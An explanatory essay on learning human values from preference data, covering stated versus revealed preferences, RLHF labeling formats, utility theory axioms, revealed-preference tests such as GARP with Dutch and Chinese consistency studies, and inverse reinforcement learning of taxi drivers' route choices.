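# Revealed and stated preferences as data for learning human values

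## What it takes to learn a utility function from human data

Preference learning is the branch of statistics and machine learning that estimates what people want from records of what they do and say. These records include purchases, driving routes, clicks, comparisons of two texts, rankings, star ratings, prices and written instructions. Recommender systems depend on preference learning, as does reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers collect people's judgments of a chatbot's answers, fit a scoring function called a reward model to those judgments, and train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. Much of the theory is older than these systems and comes from economists, psychologists and philosophers, who argued for much of the twentieth century about what a choice shows about the person who makes it.

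A person's *preference relation* is their ordering of a set of options, which specifies whether they prefer one of any two options or are indifferent. A *utility function* gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. A *response model* is an assumed rule for how a person's utilities produce the responses an observer records, such as a click, a ranking or a score of 4 out of 5.

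Nobody observes utilities, so *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) calls the utility function latent and treats learning as inferring utilities from responses. This inference requires a model of how people respond, because the same response implies different utilities under different models. Suppose someone clicks the first of ten search results. If people read all ten and click the best, the click shows that the person prefers that result to the other nine. If people read from the top and click the first tolerable result, the click shows only that the result was tolerable, and all nine others may be better.

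The simplest response model assumes that people always choose the option with the higher utility, so it cannot fit even one inconsistency, such as a person preferring answer A to answer B on Monday and B to A on Tuesday. The usual fix is a random utility model, which adds random noise to each utility and assumes the person picks the option with the highest total. Benavoli and Azzimonti trace one version, with Gaussian noise, to Thurstone in 1927 and another, with Gumbel noise, to Luce in 1959. They also model people who cannot tell close options apart and people with several conflicting utilities. The same data can produce different utility estimates depending on which of these assumptions is used.

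Instead of learning a utility function, a learner can fit a function that takes two options and predicts which one the person will prefer. Benavoli and Azzimonti describe this as the predominant method in machine learning. It can reproduce circular preferences, which a utility function cannot. But it needs a great deal of data to learn regularities that a utility function builds in, and if its predictions are circular, an AI system that has to settle on one answer has nothing to maximize.

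### Consequences and formats

Economists call a preference *revealed* if an analyst infers it from a choice whose consequences the person bears, and *stated* if the analyst infers it from what the person says when asked, in any format. Choice Modelling Academy's *Revealed and stated preference data* (2025), a set of course slides, gives the example of asking someone whether they would make a leisure trip from Sydney to Melbourne by plane, in two hours for $200, or by high-speed train, in four hours for $150. Australia has no such train, and much of the appeal of stated questions is that they can cover options that don't exist. The analyst also controls the alternatives and their attributes, knows exactly what the person turned down, and can ask many such questions in a row. But the person answers without any real money or time at stake.

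The slides place data on a range from experiments without consequences, through partly consequential experiments and field experiments, to people's own reports of real choices and then observation of behavior as it happens. So people can bear the consequences of their answers to different degrees. This is separate from the format of the answer, since any format can be used with or without consequences. People often confuse the two, perhaps because "choice" sounds like behavior and "rating" sounds like talk.

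| Format | Revealed: the person lives with the result | Stated: the person only answers |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Buying one of two train tickets | Picking the better of two chatbot answers as a paid labeler |
| Top-k | Enrolling in three courses out of twenty | Naming the best two of five answers |
| Ranking | Listing schools on a form that decides a child's place | Ordering five answers from best to worst |
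| Rating | Scoring films on a service that uses the scores to pick the next film | Scoring one answer from 1 to 5 |
| Price | Bidding in an auction where the winner pays | Naming, in a survey, the most one would pay |
| Text | Writing an order that an agent carries out | Describing one's taste in a questionnaire |

Some of the entries in these cells are hard to classify. A bid is something a person says, and the scores people give films have only a loose effect on recommendations. In such cases, the choice of column depends on the consequences, and the entry may well belong somewhere between the two.

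Comparisons of chatbot answers, the main data of RLHF, belong in the top right cell. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows an early interface from the AI company Anthropic in which a labeler converses with a model and must choose between two replies. The labeler has no use for the chosen reply afterwards, so the comparison is a stated preference in the format of a choice, like the question about Melbourne. Any confidence economists have gained from watching people spend their own money does not automatically extend to it. Other interfaces lie further along the range. ChatGPT has shown ordinary users two answers to their own question, and image generators such as Midjourney offer several pictures and train on the one the user selects. Those users wanted an answer or a picture, so they bear some of the consequences of their choice.

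The format labelers see on screen may also differ from the format of the training data. Lambert describes five-point scales that run from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle. Labelers enter a number, as they would when rating a single answer, but the number compares two answers. In Anthropic's early work, researchers used eight such levels, then kept only which answer the labeler preferred before training the reward model.

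### Three answers, A, B and C

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot a question and receives three answers. A is useless to her, B is slightly better, and C is excellent, with utilities of 0, 1 and 10. A second person reads the same answers and finds B nearly as good as C, with utilities of 0, 9 and 10. Assume that both people respond without error.

| Request | Record at 0, 1, 10 | Record at 0, 9, 10 |
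|---|---|---|
| Pick the best | C | C |
| Pick the best two | B and C | B and C |
| Rank all three | C, B, A | C, B, A |
| Rate 1 to 5, spacing scores by utility | A 1, B 1, C 5 | A 1, B 5, C 5 |
| Rate 1 to 5, spacing scores by rank | A 1, B 3, C 5 | A 1, B 3, C 5 |

The single choice doesn't show how A and B are ordered. The top-2 pick shows that B and C are both preferred to A, but not which of the two is better, so it would look the same if the utilities were 0, 10 and 1. We can infer this only if we know the person was asked to pick exactly two. For cases where people may select as many options as they like, Benavoli and Azzimonti distinguish two readings. On the traditional one, someone who selects both B and C is indifferent between them. On the more general one, neither option dominates the other. For example, C might be more accurate and B kinder, in which case describing the selection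 would take two utility functions.

A full ranking gives the whole order and nothing else. Both people produce the same one, although they disagree sharply about B.

Ratings can show how far apart a person's utilities are, but only if the analyst assumes something about how people fill in ratings. If one person's utilities for answers A, B and C are 0, 1 and 10, another's are 0, 9 and 10, and both stretch the scale evenly from 1 for their worst answer to 5 for their best, then B comes to 1.4 for the first person and 4.6 for the second. Rounded to whole numbers, their ratings are 1, 1, 5 and 1, 5, 5. These records differ, although the first loses the order of A and B and the second loses the order of B and C. Many people don't use a scale this way. Someone who puts the middle answer in the middle writes 1, 3, 5 in both cases, and an analyst who assumes even stretching would read those scores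 as utilities of 0, 5 and 10, which is wrong about both people. The wording of the scale can also affect ratings. On a scale that Lambert gives, 5 stands for "excellent" and 1 for "very poor", and a rater with high standards might never go above 4.

### When a utility function exists, and how far data pin it down

*Representability* means that some utility function, under a given response model, could have produced the data. *Identification* means that the data single out one such function, up to harmless changes of scale. Data can be representable but identify the function poorly, as with the shared ranking of A, B and C.

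The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the theorem that, for a finite set of options, an ordinal utility function, whose numbers carry only the order, can represent a preference relation if and only if the relation is complete and transitive. Completeness means that, for any two options, the person either prefers one or finds them equally good. Transitivity means that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. When both conditions hold, one can rank the options from worst to best, with ties sharing a rank, and use the ranks as utilities. If a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the function would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible.

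Completeness, which allows indifference, is easy to confuse with decisiveness. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) points out that a person equally happy with an apple and a banana does have a judgment about the pair, namely indifference, whereas a person asked to weigh justice against mercy may have none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives another possible example of a pair someone can't compare, the destruction of the pyramids of Giza and the extinction of the giant panda. If preference simply means choice, as the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938, anyone forced to choose has a preference, but the record of that choice doesn't show whether they could compare the options. Anthropic's eight-level scale had no middle, so a labeler who could not compare a warm, vague answer with a cold, precise one had to lean one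 way, and the resulting entry looked like any other.

Transitivity fails in more ordinary ways. The same encyclopedia entry describes a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the one before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighboring cups, so a person is indifferent between each cup and the next, but may clearly prefer the first cup to the last. Raters could produce the same pattern when comparing a series of chatbot answers that each differ from the next by a word, if the interface allows ties.

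A random utility model treats a cycle of preferences as noise, so whether cycles are mistakes matters to anyone fitting such a model. The standard argument that they are mistakes is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for each swap she likes. Starting with A, she trades for C, then B, then A again. After two rounds she has the stamp she started with and is 60 cents poorer. The argument assumes that each swap stays worth paying for, no matter how many she has already made, and critics dispute this. The philosopher Donald Davidson defended transitivity differently, arguing that it is part of what "preferred to" means, as it is part of what "longer than" means. He may be right about the meaning, but that gives no reason to expect labelers' choices to be transitive.

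When options vary continuously, as temperatures, prices and delays do, completeness and transitivity no longer guarantee that a utility function exists. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in the 1950s that if preferences are also continuous, a continuous utility function exists for options described by a list of real-valued attributes. Continuity means, roughly, that if every option in a sequence is at least as good as some option y, and the sequence approaches a limit, then the limit is also at least as good as y. The same must hold for sequences of options no better than y.

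A strict priority is the classic example of a preference that no utility function can represent. For example, a person might always prefer the safer of two answers, however slight the margin, and consider helpfulness only to break exact ties. If both qualities vary continuously, each level of safety would need its own interval of utility numbers to hold the differences in helpfulness, and no two intervals could overlap. Every interval contains a rational number, so each level of safety would need a different rational. That is impossible, because there are uncountably many levels of safety and only countably many rationals. The problem disappears on a finite grid. If safety and helpfulness are each scored in whole numbers from 0 to 99, the formula 100 × safety + helpfulness represents the preference. Real data sets are finite, so Debreu's condition matters mostly when a learner generalizes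 to options outside the data.

Identification is usually the tighter constraint. Any increasing transformation of an ordinal utility function represents the same preferences, so 0, 1, 10 and 0, 9, 10 and 1, 2, 3 all represent the order of A, B and C equally well. The data also seldom cover the whole order. In the running example of Benavoli and Azzimonti's tutorial, an imaginary Alice compares home temperatures between 10 and 25 degrees Celsius. She answers for 19 of the 120 possible pairs. She never prefers another temperature to 12, 16, 19 or 20, and none of the 19 pairs includes 17 or 18. Her answers therefore don't determine her favorite temperature, and a model that selects one relies on a prior assumption about the shape of utility functions, in this case that they vary smoothly.

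### Gambles, and how much better

A ranking is enough when a system can simply deliver the best answer, but not when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a chatbot can take a cautious approach that always yields B, or a bold one that yields A or C with equal probability. For a person who assigns A, B and C utilities of 0, 1 and 10, the bold approach has an expected utility of 5 and the cautious approach 1. For a person who assigns them 0, 9 and 10, the bold approach still has an expected utility of 5, but the cautious approach has 9. The chatbot should therefore be bold for the first person and cautious for the second, even though they gave identical rankings.

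Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used gambles to measure what a ranking leaves out. Offer a person either B for certain or a lottery that gives C with probability p and A otherwise, and adjust p until they are indifferent. If people value a lottery at its expected utility, then at that point

u(B) = p · u(C) + (1 − p) · u(A).

With u(A) = 0 and u(C) = 10, this reduces to u(B) = 10p. The first person is indifferent at p = 0.1 and the second at p = 0.9, so u(B) is 1 for the first and 9 for the second. A single question of this kind therefore distinguishes them, even though they rank the three options identically.

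Von Neumann and Morgenstern also worked out when the method is valid. The preference relation must now be complete and transitive over gambles as well as plain options, including gambles whose prizes are other gambles. It must also satisfy a continuity condition that, unlike Debreu's, concerns probabilities. For any three options in order of preference, some gamble between the best and the worst must be exactly as good as the middle one. Finally, the relation must satisfy independence. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to an equally weighted coin that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails, whatever the weighting. Both coins pay chocolate on tails, so the chocolate should not affect the preference.

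If and only if these four conditions hold, there is a utility function whose expected value reproduces every preference among gambles. The function is cardinal, meaning that the relative sizes of its differences are meaningful, and it can be changed only by multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant. Utilities of 5, 7 and 25 describe the first person as well as 0, 1 and 10 do, because B is still a tenth of the way from A to C. Utilities of 0, 9 and 10 would be wrong for that person because they put B nine tenths of the way. In theory, identifying the function also takes little data, since once the best and worst options have been assigned utilities, each remaining option needs only one break-even probability.

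The conditions are demanding. Continuity implies that there is some small enough risk of death a person would accept for ten dollars. Many people recoil from this, though the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Independence has the worse record with actual choosers. The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known counterexample in 1953, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory gives a version with a hundred numbered tickets. Many people take $2,400 for certain over a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people take a 33% chance of $2,500 over a 34% chance of $2,400. If they were maximizing expected utility, the first choice would require

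0.34 u(2400) > 0.33 u(2500) + 0.01 u(0),

and the second would require the reverse. No utility function yields both. These people have clear preferences and can give reasons for them (the certainty of $2,400 is worth something in itself, they might say), so it is the expected-utility response model that fails to fit.

Lambert lists further problems with responses from chatbot labelers. Preferences can shift over a long session, but the model treats each judgment as independent of the last. The visual layout of the options influences which one people favor, and measured preferences may stop being transitive as the setting becomes more complex. Despite these problems, a fitted reward model will return a number for every answer.

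Labelers rarely face gambles, so most preference learning infers the distances between utilities from how inconsistently people choose. If a person nearly always picks C over A but picks B over A only slightly more than half the time, a random utility model estimates a larger utility gap between C and A than between B and A. The Bradley–Terry model does this for pairs and the Plackett–Luce model for rankings. These estimates depend on how much noise the model assumes. Doubling both the utilities and the noise leaves every choice probability unchanged, so a large estimated gap may mean that the person cares a great deal or only that they answer consistently.

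Even gambles do not make different people's utilities comparable. Two labelers may make identical choices over answers and gambles, such as both accepting a 10% chance of C in place of B, even though one hardly cares about the difference between A and C and the other cares a great deal. Pooling labelers into one reward model therefore requires an assumption about how much weight to give each person's differences in utility.

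### From a preference to a value

A utility function that passed all these tests would still describe what someone prefers, and it would take a further argument to show what is good for them, or good at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation and distinguishes it from the claim that one thing is better than another in an impersonal sense. The first person in the example may prefer C because it flatters her. Few philosophers hold that satisfying just any preference makes a person better off. Most of those who base well-being on preferences defend a refined version of the idea, and must then argue over which preferences deserve weight. The word "value" can obscure the difference between what is preferred and what is good. In reinforcement learning, as Lambert points out, it means a numerical estimate of future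 reward, while in discussions of AI alignment it means a moral or ethical principle, and papers on RLHF use both senses without always marking which they mean. Treating a high score from a reward model as evidence of moral value requires a premise about what makes a preference worth satisfying, and data on choices, rankings or gambles cannot supply that premise, however much is collected.

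## Purchases under a budget: testing whether choices fit any utility function

Samuelson's 1938 proposal to equate preference with choice was originally about shopping. Economists already explained demand by saying that shoppers maximize utility, but nobody could measure utility, so the explanation could become circular. People bought whatever gave them the most utility, and the evidence for this was that they bought it. Samuelson started instead from prices and quantities, which anyone can record. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when another would have cost no more, the purchase reveals a preference for the first basket over the second. He required that no other purchase by the same shopper reveal the reverse, a condition economists now call the weak axiom of revealed preference.

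Given a receipt and the prices, an observer can list every basket the shopper could have afforded but turned down, whereas less is known about the options a person passed over when clicking on a search result.

The weak axiom compares two purchases at a time, but some inconsistencies only show up across three. Suppose a shopper buys one piece of fruit a day. On Monday an apple costs 2, a banana 1 and a peach 3, and she buys the apple. On Tuesday the prices, in the same order, are 3, 2 and 1, and she buys the banana. On Wednesday they are 1, 3 and 2, and she buys the peach. Each day she spends 2 and passes over a cheaper fruit, so her purchases reveal a preference for apple over banana, banana over peach and peach over apple. No two of the days conflict, because the third fruit always costs more than she spends, but no utility function fits all three.

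The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) covers cycles of any length. On occasion i, the shopper buys basket xᵢ at prices pᵢ, where any basket x costs pᵢ·x. The purchase reveals a preference for xᵢ over xⱼ if pᵢ·xⱼ ≤ pᵢ·xᵢ. The preference is strict if xⱼ was cheaper, since the shopper could then have bought xⱼ and something more. GARP allows ties but forbids any cycle of revealed preferences in which at least one preference is strict.

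The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that nothing else is needed. In the version that Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, give, a set of purchases could have come from someone maximizing a continuous and increasing utility function if and only if it contains no such cycle. One half of this is easy, because utility cannot keep rising around a loop. For the other half, Afriat showed how to build the function. Look for a number uᵢ for each basket and a positive number λᵢ for each occasion such that, for every pair of occasions,

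uᵢ ≤ uⱼ + λⱼ pⱼ·(xᵢ − xⱼ).

These are the Afriat inequalities, and they have a solution exactly when GARP holds. They are linear in the unknowns, so a computer can solve them by standard methods. λⱼ is roughly what an extra unit of money was worth to the shopper on occasion j. Given a solution, we can define the utility of any basket x, bought or not, as the smallest value of uⱼ + λⱼ pⱼ·(x − xⱼ) across all occasions j. The inequalities guarantee that each purchased basket xⱼ gets utility uⱼ. Any basket that cost no more than xⱼ on occasion j gets at most uⱼ, because the second term for that occasion is zero or negative. So no basket the shopper could afford on a given occasion had higher utility than the one they bought.

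### Measuring a violation

Suppose a shopper buys two goods on each of two trips. On the first trip, the first good costs 2 per unit and the second costs 1, written as prices (2,1). She buys 3 units of the first good and 1 of the second, written as the basket (3,1). On the second trip, the prices are (1,2) and she buys the basket (1,3).

| | Cost of (3,1) | Cost of (1,3) |
|---|---|---|
| At prices (2,1) | 7 | 5 |
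| At prices (1,2) | 5 | 7 |

On each trip she spends 7 when the other basket would have cost 5, so each purchase reveals a strict preference for the basket she bought. The Afriat inequalities become u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂ and u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible for positive λ.

Real people make mistakes, so a pass or fail result is not very informative. Afriat later proposed the critical cost efficiency index, which discounts small differences in cost. For a fraction e between 0 and 1, a purchase counts as evidence against another basket only if that basket cost less than e times what the shopper spent. The index is the largest e at which the violations disappear. Here the alternative cost 5/7 of what she spent on each trip, so the index is 5/7, or about 0.71. Some utility function ranks each purchase above every basket that cost less than 5/7 of what she paid, and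 no utility function does so for a larger fraction.

Another way to measure the violation is by how much a trader could earn from it, as Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011) do in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*. The trader buys (3,1) for 5 at prices (1,2) and sells it to the shopper for 7 at prices (2,1), then buys (1,3) for 5 at prices (2,1) and sells it to her for 7 at prices (1,2). The profit is 4 on her total spending of 14. In the records of household food spending that Echenique and colleagues analyzed, violations were common, but most would have earned a trader little.

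If the price vectors are swapped, the shopper buys (3,1) at prices (1,2) and (1,3) at prices (2,1). On each trip, her basket costs 5 and the other would have cost 7, which she could not afford. This removes the violation, but her choices no longer provide any evidence about which of the two baskets she prefers.

### Dutch households and Chinese supermarkets

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) reports the best-known large test, an online experiment that measured the quality of decisions made by 1,182 adults from a representative Dutch panel. Each subject faced 25 budgets. Each budget was a line on a screen, and the subject clicked a spot on it to divide points between two accounts at that round's exchange rate. The computer drew one of the two accounts with equal probability, and only the points in that account counted. At the end it picked one round and paid a euro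 for every four points. These choices are gambles, but GARP requires only that they maximize some utility function, which need not be expected utility.

The efficiency index averaged 0.881; 22.8% of subjects had no violations, and 45.2% scored above 0.95, a common but arbitrary threshold. To check whether chance could produce similar scores, Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 subjects who clicked at random. All of them violated GARP, and their index averaged 0.659. Most real subjects scored well above that average but below a perfect 1.

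Choi and colleagues found that households had 15 to 19 percent more wealth when the person who ran their finances scored one standard deviation higher on consistency, after allowing for income, education, occupation and family structure. The link barely changed when they added controls for past income, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness and expected lifespan. They take this as evidence of a general ability to make decisions. However, the main estimate is based on only 517 households, and a correlation cannot establish that consistency made anyone richer.

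A person can also score well while choosing badly. Someone who puts every point in the same account in every round gets a perfect 1, even though in many rounds that account costs more and pays less with the same probability. To catch this, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each choice, with the accounts and their prices swapped. The mirror image should be equally acceptable when both accounts are equally likely to pay. With these choices added, the average index fell to 0.733.

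Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, compared an experiment of this kind with real shopping by the same people. They used the purchase records of 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China and treated each month's meat and vegetable purchases as one choice between two goods, which gave 24 choices per person over 2019 and 2020. The average index was 0.946, and 15.5% of shoppers had no violations. The same people then made 22 choices between risky accounts, much like the Dutch subjects, and averaged 0.941.

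Those averages are close, but people's scores on the screen and in the shop were uncorrelated, which makes it harder to argue that they reflect a general ability. In a second experiment, with 302 other customers, Chen and colleagues compared three on-screen tasks: choosing risky accounts, sharing money with a stranger, and dividing a budget between ham and tomatoes. The correlations between these scores ran from 0.25 to 0.41. The index may partly measure how well someone handles budget lines on a screen. That skill could still be associated with wealth, but the index would then be weaker evidence of how the person shops.

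The high supermarket average is also weaker evidence of utility maximization than it appears. Chen and colleagues compared each shopper with versions of the same shopper whose spending shares had been shuffled among the months, a stricter comparison than random clicking. On this test, 77% of people in the experiment qualified as approximate utility maximizers, but only 23% of those in the supermarket did. If a shopper spends roughly the same fraction on meat every month, shuffling the fractions changes little, and the high index is little evidence that the shopper responds carefully to prices.

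### An order with gaps

Even flawless data can fit utility functions that rank the same baskets differently. The consistent shopper from earlier bought (3,1) at prices (1,2) and (1,3) at prices (2,1). With both λ's set to 1, the Afriat inequalities only require that the utilities of the two baskets differ by no more than 2. Utilities of 0 and 0 satisfy this, as do 1 and 0, or 0 and 1, so she may be indifferent or prefer either basket.

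The size of the difference between two fitted utilities doesn't measure strength of preference either. Larger λ's allow larger differences, and the fitted function is only ordinal, like one fitted to a ranking. Measuring strength of preference requires other data, such as lottery choices, or further assumptions.

The purchases do limit what she can consistently buy at new prices. Suppose both goods now cost 1 and the shopper has 4 to spend. If she bought less than one unit of the second good, say (3.5, 0.5), she would contradict her earlier choice. At prices (1,2), she spent 5 on (3,1) when (3.5, 0.5) would have cost only 4.5, and today she could afford (3,1) again. Buying less than one unit of the first good would also be inconsistent. Everything from (3,1) to (1,3) is consistent with her earlier purchases, so the theory predicts that range but not where in it she will buy.

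Her two trips don't show how she ranks (2,2), which would have cost 6 both times. Afriat's function puts it at least as high as the worse of her two baskets because the function is concave, meaning roughly that mixtures get higher utility than extremes. A different increasing function could put (2,2) below both baskets and still fit the purchases. Concavity is an assumption that more purchases of this kind could never refute, because any purchases from straight-line budgets that fit an increasing utility function also fit a concave one.

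### How many purchases it takes

Explaining past purchases is easier than predicting new ones. A function built by Afriat's method has a piece for every observation, so it can grow as complicated as the data it explains. In *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*, Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2018) study a learner that sees a person's purchases at prices and budgets drawn from an unknown distribution, and must predict what the same person will buy at new prices and budgets from that distribution. They cite Beigman and Vohra (2006), who showed that if the utility function may be any increasing function, no finite number of purchases can guarantee useful predictions for every distribution, however much computing power the learner has.

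Learning becomes possible once the learner restricts the functions it considers. Zadimoghaddam and Roth start with linear utility, where each good has a fixed value per unit and the shopper can buy at most one unit of it. Such a shopper buys whatever offers the most value for money until it runs out, then moves on to the next good. If she buys more coffee than tea when coffee costs twice as much, then coffee must be worth at least twice as much to her. Each purchase tightens bounds on ratios of this kind. For n goods, the method needs a number of purchases on the order of

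n² ln(n²/δ) / δ

to have a probability of at least 1 − δ of finding a function that predicts new purchases correctly at least 1 − δ of the time. With ten goods and δ = 0.05, the formula comes to about 15,000, ignoring a constant factor. That is a century of shopping three times a week. It is a guarantee for the worst case, and fewer purchases may well do in practice, but this is already the easy case. Linear utility rules out the ordinary experience that a second coffee is worth less than the first. Zadimoghaddam and Roth also handle goods with diminishing returns, as long as the value of each good does not depend on the others, at the price of a larger bound.

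A utility function may not be learnable even if the theory permits only one, up to scale. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) show in *Recovering Utility* that a learner can fit larger and larger sets of choices with functions that converge to the wrong one. For choices between uncertain payments, the estimates approach the true function with enough well-chosen comparisons, assuming people prefer an option that pays more whatever happens. This works even if people make mistakes, provided they remain reliably more likely to choose the option they prefer.

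### What the shopper has to be like

The test depends on the assumption that more is better. Without it, a function that gives every basket the same utility would fit any purchases, so there would be nothing to test. The assumption is reasonable for money, but less so for vegetables that will rot or for hours of video.

The observer must also know the options and prices as the shopper saw them. The experiments showed the budget line on a screen, but supermarket shoppers never saw one, so Chen and colleagues had to construct it from average shelf prices and what each person spent that month. They assumed that tastes for meat and vegetables don't depend on what else the person buys. Shoppers also misread prices, for instance by giving too much weight to the first digit.

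The test also assumes that tastes stay the same. The supermarket customers favored vegetables in spring, and their choices differed between discounted and full-price goods. An observer who pools the year's receipts may mistake a seasonal change in taste for inconsistency.

Finally, the choice has to reflect a preference. In the second Chinese experiment, about a quarter of people picked an option near the middle whenever the two prices were similar, both when taking risks and when sharing money. They may like balance, or they may have been avoiding the effort of thinking it through. Their choices can pass the test either way, but in the second case the fitted utility function would describe a habit. Hidden goals and mistaken beliefs cause the same problem, which is worse for sequences of actions, such as a driver's turns.

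A well-known example from the economist Amartya Sen challenges these assumptions without involving a change of taste or a mistake. A guest at a party is offered a tray with several pears and one apple, and he takes a pear. Had there been a second apple, he would have taken an apple, because he likes apples better but thinks it rude to take the last one. Judged by his choices alone, he prefers a pear to an apple and an apple to a pear, and the second apple should have made no difference. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Sen concludes that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without looking at something outside them, such as the person's aims, values or norms.

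*Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) compares the apple case with another of Sen's. A man invites a woman he has just met for coffee, and she accepts rather than go home. He adds that they could also smoke marijuana, and she goes home. She learned something about him from the added option, whereas the guest learned nothing from the second apple, which instead changed what taking an apple would mean.

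Defenders of the standard theory reply that the options are badly described. Taking the last apple and taking one of two apples are different acts, and if they count as different options, the guest is consistent. He ranks one of two apples first, a pear second and the last apple third. Bhattacharyya and colleagues generalize this reply by having the analyst specify when choosing the same thing from two menus counts as the same act. They show that this restores consistency in such cases, but they still agree with Sen on the main point. The analyst must already know something about the guest's motives to tell that being the last apple matters and that its position on the tray does not. I don't see how a learner could get that knowledge from the choices alone.

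Without such a limit, any choices can be made consistent by redescribing the options. The shopper whose index was 5/7 becomes perfectly consistent if (3,1) on the first trip and (3,1) on the second count as different baskets. If every option is treated as unique to its occasion, no behavior can be inconsistent, and past choices predict nothing about future ones.

The supermarket data show one way to test a redescription of goods, in this case treating spring and winter food as different goods. This made shoppers look more consistent, with the lower of the two seasonal indices averaging 0.012 above the index for both seasons together. But smaller sets of purchases contain fewer chances for conflict, so Chen and colleagues also divided the same months at random, which produced a gain of 0.010. The difference between the two gains was statistically significant, so the seasons do seem to matter,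 but most of the apparent improvement came from having fewer purchases to compare.

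## Drivers' routes: inferring goals from sequences of actions

Shoppers want the goods they buy, but drivers seldom make a turn for its own sake. They take a slow street because it leads to a fast one, so an observer has to look at whole routes to work out what they like. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for doing this. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward, which is a number for each step an agent takes, and an algorithm searches for the behavior that collects the most total reward. IRL starts with the behavior and searches for the reward. The engineer Rudolf Kálmán posed an early version of the problem in 1964, and the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave it its modern form in 2000.

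To apply IRL to driving, the observer models the road network as a Markov decision process. Its states are road segments, its actions are the turns available at the end of each segment, and a transition rule specifies where each turn leads. The reward is a utility function for single steps, and the utility of a route is the sum of its rewards. This sum cannot represent every preference. Suppose a driver will pay one toll to save ten minutes but won't pay a second to save ten more. If every toll lowers the reward by the same amount, no reward fits both decisions, so the state would also have to record how many tolls she has already paid.

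### From routes to rewards

IRL needs a response model, because real drivers don't always take the best route. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed one that later work on routes still uses. They describe each route by a list of counts f, such as miles of interstate and number of left turns, and give each count a weight θ. The total reward of a route is θ·f, and the probability that a driver takes it is

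P(route) = exp(θ·f) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(θ·f) over all the routes under consideration between the same two points. The probability of a route therefore grows exponentially with its reward. If the only two routes have total rewards of −10 and −12, the driver takes the better one e² ≈ 7.4 times as often as the other, or 88% of the time.

The exponential form comes from a principle for choosing among probability distributions. Many distributions over routes would reproduce the drivers' average counts. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with maximum entropy, which favors no route over another beyond what matching those averages requires. Fitting the weights then takes four steps:

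1. Average the counts over the recorded trips, to find, say, 1.5 left turns per trip.
2. Guess the weights and calculate the average counts the formula predicts.
3. Raise the weight of anything drivers did more often than predicted, and lower the weight of anything they did less often.
4. Repeat until the predicted and recorded averages match.

A city has too many routes to list, so the algorithm works backward from the destination. For each road segment, it adds up the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to finish the trip from there. These sums give the probability of each turn, and a forward pass then uses those probabilities to compute the expected number of visits to each segment.

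With only two routes, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one option is a logistic function of the difference in utility. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of the field, shows that the formula also matches recursive logit, a random utility model from transport economics in which the driver chooses one road at a time. Like other models of this type, the formula has the weakness of assuming that the relative odds of two routes don't depend on what other routes exist. Suppose a highway and a back road are equally good, so each gets half the drivers. If the back road then splits in two around a small park, it counts as two routes, and the formula gives the highway only a third.

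Ziebart and colleagues compared their model with one in which drivers judge each turn by the best route available after it. This second model predicts that half the drivers would take the highway. Ziebart and colleagues consider its behavior a defect because, on some road layouts, it assigns unequal shares of drivers to equally good routes, and the shares change on the return trip. But routes that differ only in which side of a park they pass are nearly the same, and transport economists have developed several corrections for such overlap.

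### Pittsburgh taxis and Google Maps

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who drove over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. The records yielded about 13,000 trips, and the researchers discarded roughly 30% of them as too short, too circular or too noisy. They used a fifth of the rest to fit weights for 22 features, covering road type, speed, number of lanes and kind of turn, and then predicted the other 7,403 trips from their start and end points. In 53.0% of these trips, the predicted route matched at least 90% of the distance driven. The figure was 43.1% for predicting the fastest route and 50.8% for the best version of the turn-by-turn model.

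The scale of the reward depends on how noisy the drivers' choices are, so the researchers converted the weights into seconds by fixing the speed of interstate driving at 65 miles per hour. For instance, each additional road segment was equivalent to adding 1.4 seconds to the trip. This measurement is cardinal, but it pools data from 25 people who drove for a living, often with a passenger who may have had their own route preferences.

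Once the weights are known, the formula can also help infer where a driver is going. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a destination given the first part of a trip is proportional to how common the destination is, multiplied by how probable that first part would be for someone going there. A taxi heading west is probably not going to the east side of town, because few good routes there begin by going west.

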